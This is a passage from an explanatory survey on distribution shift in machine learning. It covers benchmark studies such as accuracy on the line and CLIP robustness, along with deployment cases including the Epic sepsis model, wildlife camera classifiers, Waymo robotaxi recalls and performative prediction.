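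Because the data stayed fixed, the 12.5 points must come from the learner, but the two models also had different architectures, which makes the result harder to explain. The new method doesn't remove the problem either. It scored 98.3% at familiar hospitals, and on the satellite images it scored 62.8% on familiar data but 35.8% in the worst region in later years. On the toxic comments it improved accuracy in the worst category from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li, Kumar and Pathak judged that, before their own work, the only approach to make significant progress was widening the training data until it covered everything.

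### Accuracy that rises in step

"More data" can mean more examples from the same source, examples from more environments, or examples more like those in deployment. A new dataset often brings some of each, which makes it hard to tell which of these helped.

The best evidence on the effect of data quantity comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks on random samples of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, ranging from 1% to 80% of the training set. They tested each network on CIFAR-10's own test photos and on a later recreation of the dataset. Larger samples improved accuracy on both. When the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other, these networks and others with different designs, sizes and lengths of training fell almost perfectly along a single line (R² = 0.99).

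The line is straight only after a change of scale. If Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + v

where u and v are the same for every model. Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a relation could arise. Suppose each model has a certain skill and each image a certain difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If difficulties follow a bell curve and the new images are harder on average, all models lose ground together in just this way.

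For example, if u = 1 and v = −0.35, a model with 75% accuracy on the old data gets about 63% on the new data, and a model with 95% gets about 90%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 5 without any examples from the new source. This is the strongest argument for collecting more data, but it holds only while accuracy on the old data keeps rising. If noisy labels or missing information cap that accuracy at 85%, accuracy on the new data stops at about 75%, and more examples from the old source don't raise it further.

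Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and found the pattern in several real shifts. On satellite images from later years, the R² between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.98. On wildlife photos from new cameras, it was 0.88 for networks first trained on ImageNet but only 0.54 for those trained from scratch. The ImageNet networks also followed a different line, so the earlier training had changed the relation between the two accuracies rather than only moving the models along the same line.

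The pattern did not hold for the hospitals in Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one, so their ordinary test scores would not have helped a hospital choose between them. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it.

### CLIP and the drawings on the web

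In 2021 an OpenAI system called CLIP scored far above the line that ImageNet models follow when their accuracy on shifted test sets is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the best match, so it needs no ImageNet training.

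Their comparison pairs CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on the original ImageNet test.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (odd positions and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP shows what researchers call effective robustness, meaning that its accuracy on new data is higher than its accuracy on the old data would predict. It loses some of this robustness when it is adapted to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled photos, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

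CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined these differences one at a time: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the use of text in training and at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet photos and trained a CLIP-style model on the captioned photos. It was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Models trained without text on a broader collection of Flickr images were about as robust as CLIP-style models trained on the same collection. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse source of images, and that the other factors, including the size of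 the training set, contributed little or nothing.

Diverse images might help because the model learns what a dog looks like in general, or just because it has seen plenty of sketched dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, using LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions (such as drawings, paintings and cartoons), then trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions than models trained on an equally large mixed sample. The researchers concluded that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation comes from having seen the test styles in training.

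An earlier experiment by the same group had pointed the other way. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the web images most similar to the test images, until the training set was no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. The two results are consistent if accuracy depends on having seen the style rather than near-copies of the particular test images. A model that has seen sketched cats and sketched cars may well recognise an unfamiliar sketch of a dog. This is a real ability, similar to the way Kang's video models handled new combinations of familiar objects, but it does not extend to new styles.

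The dispute hardly matters to a company choosing a product, since CLIP recognises sketches either way, but it does matter for the strong claim that data alone cannot solve the problem. Those sketches came from the web without anyone planning for the test, which suggests that sufficiently broad collection can cover many settings in advance. But it covers only settings that people have already photographed, drawn and uploaded, and the web has few images from the scanner that a hospital will buy next year.

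### When a second hospital makes things worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding data from a second hospital can make a model less accurate for some patients. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels to compare models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on data from two. They tested both kinds on patients from both hospitals and measured accuracy in whichever group of patients the model handled worst. In 43% of the comparisons, the model trained on two hospitals did worse on this measure than a model trained on one.

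Compton and colleagues explain this result by a new spurious feature that merging the data creates. The second hospital's images made the training data larger, more varied and more like the test data, but they also made an image's origin a clue to its diagnosis. Suppose 5% of X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and 40% at the other. The odds of pneumonia are then nearly 13 times as high for an image from the second hospital. Images carry traces of their origin, such as the scanner's contrast or a marker in the corner, so a network trained on both hospitals can improve its average score by identifying where an image came from. It then tends to miss pneumonia at the first hospital and overdiagnose it at the second. A network trained on one hospital's images gains nothing from such traces, because all the images share them.

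Sampling the data so that the disease is equally common at both hospitals helped in some cases but not reliably, and it usually means discarding images. The result is also limited as evidence against adding data. In the other 57% of comparisons, adding the second hospital did not cause this harm. The researchers also looked at the worst group rather than the average, and they did not test on a third hospital. With thirty hospitals instead of two, the hospital-specific traces in the images would be harder to exploit if disease rates tracked them less closely. Merging datasets can also improve performance, as it did in Cohen's comparison of X-ray collections.

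Adding examples from a single source can also do harm. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels together with nuisance features, which carry no useful signal about the label, are enough to make models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. The paper proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Spurious features worsen the problem because a model can learn them instead of the more complicated features it ought to use, which leaves more of the input as nuisance. The theory did not establish whether this happens at realistic scale.

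### Ten million rows

The largest direct test of how the amount of training data affects performance under real shifts uses tables instead of images. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) assembled eight prediction tasks, including cooking times, food deliveries, weather, bank fraud and flight delays. For each task, they trained models on random samples of 10,000 to around ten million rows and kept the test cases fixed. The out-of-distribution test cases came from a later period in seven tasks and from different queries in the eighth, a search engine task. They also held out a random sample from the training period as an in-distribution test.

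On most tasks, training on more rows improved predictions for the later period, in some cases up to the largest size. Some gains were small. For cooking times, the error of a standard decision-tree method fell by about 2.5% as the training set grew 900-fold. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the in-step pattern holds for tables too.

The exception depends on how the researchers chose the model. Developers usually train many candidate models, with different settings and stopping points, and pick the one that scores best on a validation set. For flight delays, the training flights ran from 2016 to 2022, the validation flights were from 2023 and the test flights from 2024. When Rubachev and colleagues chose models by their scores on the 2023 flights, performance on 2024 generally held steady or improved as rows were added. Choosing by scores on held-out flights from the training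 years instead, as is routine, made little difference with small training sets. Beyond about a million rows, neural networks chosen this way kept improving on the training years but got worse on 2024. The same happened with weather and cooking times. Models based on decision trees were less affected, showing smaller gains or a mild decline.

Model size is probably part of the reason. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small networks of different widths and found that larger networks did better on familiar data, by a margin that increased with the size of the training set. On the shifted tests, networks with around 100,000 parameters were usually good enough, and larger ones brought no consistent benefit. A developer who has ten million rows and judges networks only on familiar data will therefore pick a larger network, which better captures the details of 2016 to 2022, including those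 that no longer hold.

They also tried a harsher version in which the training rows came from a narrow window. For flights, this was March to December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted air travel. They compared two ways of using between 5,000 and 40,000 validation rows that resembled the test cases. An ordinary neural network used them only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. TabPFN, a model pretrained on other tables, reads labelled rows as part of its input, so it received the validation rows along with the training rows. The validation rows helped TabPFN a great deal when there were few training rows, but its predictions for 2024 got worse as the researchers added more pandemic flights. The ordinary network generally stayed stable or improved, and it did about as well with 5,000 validation rows as with 40,000.

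These results partly support and partly weaken the claim that data alone cannot help. Ten million rows from the wrong years can be worse than one million if nothing in the procedure checks them against other years. But the check needed only a few thousand rows, and a developer could have collected them before deployment, since they came from 2023 and the test flights came from 2024. The study doesn't show how much of the gap remained, because nobody trained a model on the 2024 flights for comparison. It also covers only eight tasks, and the decline was clear in three of them.

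### Do in-step benchmarks test the right thing?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if accuracy on new data usually rises with accuracy on old data, this is a sign that the benchmark is unsuited to testing for spurious features. They therefore do not take the pattern as support for relying on ordinary training plus more data.

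Colored MNIST shows how this could happen. If its test environment had kept colour 80% reliable instead of reversing it, a network that follows colour would score 80% there and one that follows shape would score 75%, the same order as in training. Networks that relied more on colour would have higher accuracy in both training and test, so the two accuracies would rise together, and ERM would beat every method that tries to discard colour. These results would not show how the networks perform when colour no longer predicts the label. Salaudeen and colleagues worked out conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under those conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined have such a correlation.

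If they are right, the near-tie in DomainBed is weaker evidence about the specialised methods than it seemed. Those methods give up some useful features in case the features stop being useful in a new setting. A benchmark in which the features stay useful can measure only the accuracy lost by giving them up.

The case for avoiding features such as colour, background or scanner contrast depends on how likely they are to mislead in a new setting. If they remain about as informative in most new cities and hospitals as in the old ones, then benchmarks on which accuracy in the old and new settings rises together are realistic, and a developer who cares about average accuracy should use those features and collect more data. A developer who cares about accuracy at the worst hospital has more reason to worry about relying on them. Findings on how often real shifts reverse a feature are mixed so far.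 Rubachev and colleagues cite two earlier studies of tabular data that found a positive correlation between accuracy in the old and new settings, and a 2023 study by Teney and colleagues that found negative correlations in some real datasets. Camelyon17 shows no clear relation between the two accuracies, and may be a better test of reliance on spurious features than benchmarks on which they rise together.

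### Quantity, variety and closeness

The experiments disagree less once they are sorted by what the researchers changed in the training data.

| Study | Quantity | Variety | Closeness | Result on the shifted or worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 | Same | Same | Better, along a fixed line |
| Koh and colleagues, wheat | About the same | Somewhat greater | Greater | 63.3% instead of 49.6% |
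| Fang and colleagues | Varied separately | Varied | Varied along with variety | Robustness depended on the source of the images, hardly on their number |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024 | Same | Less | Less | Much worse on drawings |
| Compton and colleagues | Greater | Greater | Greater | Worse in 43% of comparisons |
| Rubachev and colleagues | 10,000 to about ten million rows | Same | Varied in the validation data | Usually better, sometimes worse beyond a million rows |

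Closeness to the new setting has the most consistent record, with Compton's hospitals as the main exception, but the kind of closeness matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. Some had been pretrained on such images and others on ImageNet's everyday photos. On four classification datasets, the first group was no more accurate on clean images and no more stable on images degraded by simulated cloud and sensor faults, and it became more overconfident. The networks' ranking on clean images was also a poor guide to their ranking under severe simulated damage, another exception to the in-step pattern. These shifts were artificial, so they are weaker evidence than a real change of region or sensor, but they suggest that matching the subject matter is not enough if the training images lack the conditions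 that cause errors.

The effect of variety is harder to judge, because none of these experiments changed it alone. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the drawings, they made the training set both less varied and less like the test. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of training images fixed, replace some of the photographs with paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys, but no sketches, and test on sketches. If adding more styles steadily raised accuracy towards that of a model trained on sketches, it would be the best evidence yet against the strong claim.

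## Failures and successes of deployed systems

Hospitals, biologists and taxi companies that use machine-learning systems find out what consequences errors have and which remedies help. Their records are harder to interpret than experimental results because several things usually change at once.

### An X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, simulated a screening programme with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Nobody used their pneumonia classifier on patients, but companies were hurrying to develop similar ones. Zech and colleagues measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a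 perfect ranking.

A classifier trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than its AUC on each training hospital separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH). On new images from the two hospitals combined, its AUC was 0.931. This combined figure is misleading because it makes the Indiana result look like a loss of skill in a new place.

A network can score well at detecting pneumonia in X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai and NIH by recognising the hospital, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images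 from each. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients gave it strong clues, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital even without a token.

The researchers then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

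The difference in disease rates is label shift. Part of the difference is also concept shift, because Mount Sinai's labels counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The traces of the hospital in each image are the same spurious feature as in Compton's merged collections, and more X-rays from the same two hospitals would have left them just as predictive. Still, the classifier trained on all the images from both hospitals, whose disease rates were very unequal, scored 0.815 in Indiana. The one trained on 20,000 balanced patients scored 0.732, and those trained on either hospital alone scored 0.725 and 0.756. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these differences may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that adding the second hospital did harm there.

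Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told the two groups of images apart without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward images and 32.8% in the emergency department images, so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

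Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients, who had sepsis in 7% of their hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*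 cites AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The gap came partly from a difference in how sepsis was defined, as well as from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. This difference in definitions is concept shift. If Epic's training labels also came from billing codes, more records labelled that way would only have made the model better at predicting billing codes.

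The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. That weakness would exist at every hospital, including those that supplied the training data, so distribution shift doesn't explain it.

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the model produced 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

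The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. This change in the patients was covariate shift. There was also concept shift if the same vital signs and test results implied a different risk of sepsis in COVID-19 patients. More records from before the pandemic would not have included any COVID-19 patients.

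Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, based on decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. It also learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

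False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. On a scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's setting.

All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own patients before using it, so this is a success for adaptation. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show how the untuned model would perform. Local data may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis. The new version did better at every site tested, but adoption has been slow. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

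### Wildlife cameras and the "transferability crisis"

Biologists use image classifiers to sort millions of photos of wild animals taken by motion-activated cameras. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that the accuracy figures published with such models mislead users. A test set cannot contain every combination of distance, angle, background and neighbouring species, so they think a good score does not justify claiming that a model will work elsewhere. Their article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies. In one study of models that track the posture of birds in flocks, the models with the best scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand.

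In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species in photos from 18 studies in ten US states. Its accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36% on new collections. The 36% was on photos from Missouri, and the network scored 51% and 56% on two other US collections and 91% on photos from Saskatchewan in Canada. A second network had the easier task of detecting whether a photo contained an animal, and its accuracy generally fell less, from 97% on familiar collections to between 91% and 94% on photos from New Zealand, Tanzania and South Africa.

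Tabak and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds are the cause, a spurious feature like the pasture behind the cows. The mix of species also differs between sites, which is label shift. A site may even have animals that the network has no label for. *Is conservation AI ready?*, which examines automated identification in Colombia, warns that a classifier may give such an animal the most similar label it has, unless the software allows the label "unknown".

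More photos from the same 18 studies would probably have done little, because the network was already about 97% accurate on them. The researchers had discarded more than half of their 6.3 million photos so that a few common species, chiefly cattle, would not dominate. Adding new studies did raise accuracy on outside collections, as the researchers found by training networks on one study, then three, then six, and so on up to 18. This is some evidence against the strong claim that more data cannot solve the problem, but with all 18 studies the Missouri result was still 36%.

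Tabak and colleagues suggest using the general network to remove empty photos, which can save thousands of hours of work. Where the existing species classifier fails, they suggest training a new one on local photos. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want authors to publish their test images and state the conditions in which a model should work. They also recommend online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled photos before adopting it. Until someone finds a better kind of benchmark, they consider data from the deployment the only true test.

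### Robotaxis in unusual situations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A recall is often a software update to cars that stay on the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but in some circumstances drove on before the bus had switched off the lights or folded the arm away. Distribution shift is a poor explanation for this, because the cars responded correctly to the bus at first and then left too soon. More recordings of drivers who wait might have helped, but so might an explicit rule. Waymo updated the software in all the affected cars.

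That same month, power cuts in San Francisco stopped robotaxis in traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Losing the signals across a whole district is a larger covariate shift than losing a single traffic light, because it also changes how everyone else drives. More recordings from ordinary days would contain many individual broken lights but few blackouts.

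In April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept away an empty Waymo taxi, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in the decision that followed detection: on faster roads, a car could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Floods are in the long tail for a fleet that already drives in Texas, so more trips would eventually have supplied examples. But more trips in dry weather would not have helped, and a company would not want to collect many examples by letting its cars drive into water.

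Freeway construction zones have been the most persistent problem. In June 2026 Waymo reported that its cars could enter them and drive at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the car failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recognition failure could be a case of covariate shift, and more examples of closed lanes would plausibly help. Better recognition would not by itself correct the car's priorities, because the car also has to weigh one danger against another.

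The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over the closed-lane incidents and once because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

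Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than this list suggests. Its cars had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company calculates from these data that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Rivers notes that Waymo has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both figures are the company's own, and ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* describes an earlier favourable study as company-backed. A fair comparison also has to use human drivers on similar roads in similar weather, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive.

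The failures and the crash record are compatible. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the eleven closed-lane incidents, which happened within 40 days, amount to about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips avoid freeways. A system can fail repeatedly in one kind of situation and still have a low average crash rate if the situation is rare or the failures seldom end in a crash. The crash record is good evidence that these cars cope with the ordinary variety of city streets, but weak evidence about how they handle floods.

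### Keeping the system where it works

A company can also reduce distribution shift by choosing the conditions in which it operates. Suppose a car makes one serious error per million trips in ordinary weather and one per thousand in heavy rain, and heavy rain affects 2% of trips. The overall error rate is

R_Q = 0.98 × R_ordinary + 0.02 × R_rain

which comes to about 21 serious errors per million trips. If the company suspends service in heavy rain, its cars make about one per million. It has given up 2% of its trips and removed 95% of its errors, although the cars are no better at driving in rain than before.

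According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim response to the flood was to tighten the weather limits on where its cars operate and to update their maps. All affected cars had the change by April 20, the day the water swept away the car in San Antonio. Withdrawing from freeways was the same kind of remedy. Such restrictions work if someone can tell in advance, for instance from a map or a weather forecast, that a trip will leave the permitted conditions. School buses and police officers can appear on any street, so a company that wants to keep driving in cities has to improve how its cars respond to them.

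Detailed maps reduce how much a self-driving car has to infer from its cameras. The car can check its camera images against the mapped positions of lanes and traffic lights, even at a junction it has never crossed. This only helps if someone has surveyed that junction, and the map can become a hindrance when construction workers close a lane that it shows as open.

Remote help covers some of the remaining cases. When a car has low confidence in what to do, it can stop and request advice from a person. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one request every ten hours, and each answer takes two minutes. On average, three or four helpers will be busy at a time. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, that average rises to 200. Remote help therefore suits rare problems that affect cars independently, but it copes badly with a shift that affects the whole fleet at once. Stopping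 has the same limitation, because many stationary cars can block a district.

A company can also expand in stages, starting in a new city with human drivers behind the wheel, or with a few cars on a few streets, and opening the service more widely as it collects local recordings and corrects mistakes. By the time most residents can order a ride, the company already has data from their city, so it is no longer an unseen environment. By May 2026 Waymo had commercial services in 11 US markets but broad public access in only five, according to International Business Times UK.

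Hospitals that tune Epic's model on their own patients and biologists who train on their own photos also rely on local data. These successes make the lack of general out-of-distribution ability less serious than it sounds, and they show that extra data can be very effective when it comes from the setting where the system is used. They do not refute either claim about the problem, because both concern what a system can do without data from Q, and these remedies either use such data or avoid the conditions that would require it.

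### Who counts the failures

Records of use show harm and scale that a benchmark cannot. Nurses had to deal with thousands of extra alerts while COVID-19 patients filled their wards. When thousands of cars run the same software, a defect in it affects them all. In the flood recall, the regulator estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

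It is much harder to learn from these records how common such failures are. News reports cover a swept-away taxi but not a million uneventful trips, while figures favourable to a company often come from the company itself. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without checking them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study, so many failures may go unnoticed. Reviews that gather all the outside studies of a product are less selective than single cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, which also predict outcomes such as readmissions and missed appointments, had lower and more variable AUCs in real-world studies than in the company's own reports. Even such a review covers only the hospitals that checked the models and published their results.

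A low AUC doesn't prove that a system is useless. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. The alerts may not have caused this, because a hospital that introduces them may improve its care in other ways at the same time. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* covered 36 studies of sepsis alerts, but only six assigned patients or wards at random and only four involved machine learning.

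A deployed system can also change the data used to judge it. The clinical definition of sepsis in the 2026 study depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and tested for infection. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a correctly predicted case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

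None of these cases includes a comparison that would measure how much the shift itself reduces accuracy. For the sepsis model, a hospital could run two copies of the new version on the same patients, one tuned on local records and one not, with the scores hidden from all staff, including the doctors who decide which patients had sepsis. The difference in accuracy between the copies would show how much the untuned one loses for lack of data from that hospital.

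## Why deployment conditions cannot be fully listed or tested beforehand

A hospital has to run a sepsis model on its own patients to measure how well it works on them. To know beforehand, the developer would have to list the conditions in which the model might be used and then show that it works in all of them. The list may omit a condition that nobody thought of, and even a long test without failures could then miss it. If the list were complete, the developer would still have a great deal of testing to do.

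### Counting the combinations

Suppose a driving company describes each trip by 20 yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a lane is closed. These factors have 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and 30 factors would have about a billion. A simulator that checked one combination per second would need 12 days for the 20 factors and 34 years for the 30.

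The number of possible combinations overstates how many tests are needed to find a failure that depends on only a few factors. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings among 30 factors, because each test covers 435 pairs. A failure that needs five particular settings occurs in one of every 32 combinations, so a few hundred random combinations would almost certainly include it. Only failures that depend on many factors at once require anything like a billion tests.

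Factors missing from the list are a bigger obstacle, because developers often don't discover that a factor matters until it has caused a failure. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, when nobody could have listed COVID-19 as a condition to test. The metal tokens that helped Zech's network recognise hospitals were visible on the X-rays, but a developer listing what affects a diagnosis of pneumonia would have had little reason to include them. EASA's definition of complete data has the same weakness, since it depends on which parameters the developer chooses.

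### Predictions that change the outcome

Deploying a system can also create conditions that did not exist before. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol, which may deter crime.

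Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases after people start using that model. The model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[L(z; θ)], where the case z comes from D(θ)

When a bank lends on a model's advice, the deployment distribution Q depends on which model it chooses, whereas in ordinary machine learning Q is the same for every model. The bank cannot sample from a model's Q until it starts lending on that model's advice.

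Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose 70% of a bank's riskiest applicants default when everyone pays the same interest rate. The bank then sets interest rates by its default forecasts, and every percentage point a forecast is above 50% adds 0.2 points to that 70% default rate. A forecast of 70% therefore leads to a default rate of 74%. If the bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 74%, the default rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both converge to 75%.

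Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would not change it. A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. In the loan example, a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error than the stable forecast of 75%, even though only about 77% of the applicants would then default. The higher forecast pushes more people into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A model's error in deployment can therefore be low partly because its forecasts changed the outcomes, in this case leaving the applicants worse off.

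Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle, and neural networks usually violate convexity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that algorithms reach stability, however the population responds, if they keep updating and do nearly as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight. But these algorithms learn from deployment, so the result doesn't help a bank that wants to test its model before deploying it.

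Some people respond to a model by trying to defeat it. If a fraud detector blocks one kind of payment, criminals have a reason to switch to another, and the training data then describe frauds that no longer work. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to get a different output, as a case of performative prediction. Other responses are more benign, as when doctors act on a warning to prevent an illness. A patient who stays well because of the alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that such preventive actions can make the model's performance worse.

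Data collected after deployment may also contain the model's own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 in which models trained repeatedly on generated text degenerated or lost part of the range of the original data. Adding such data can therefore narrow what a model covers.

How much a model's predictions change what it is predicting depends on the application. Storms do not respond to weather forecasts, and one small lender's model will hardly change how a country borrows. Where the response is strong, though, data collected beforehand does not contain it, just as such data did not contain the city council's vote on right turns.

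### Miles without a failure

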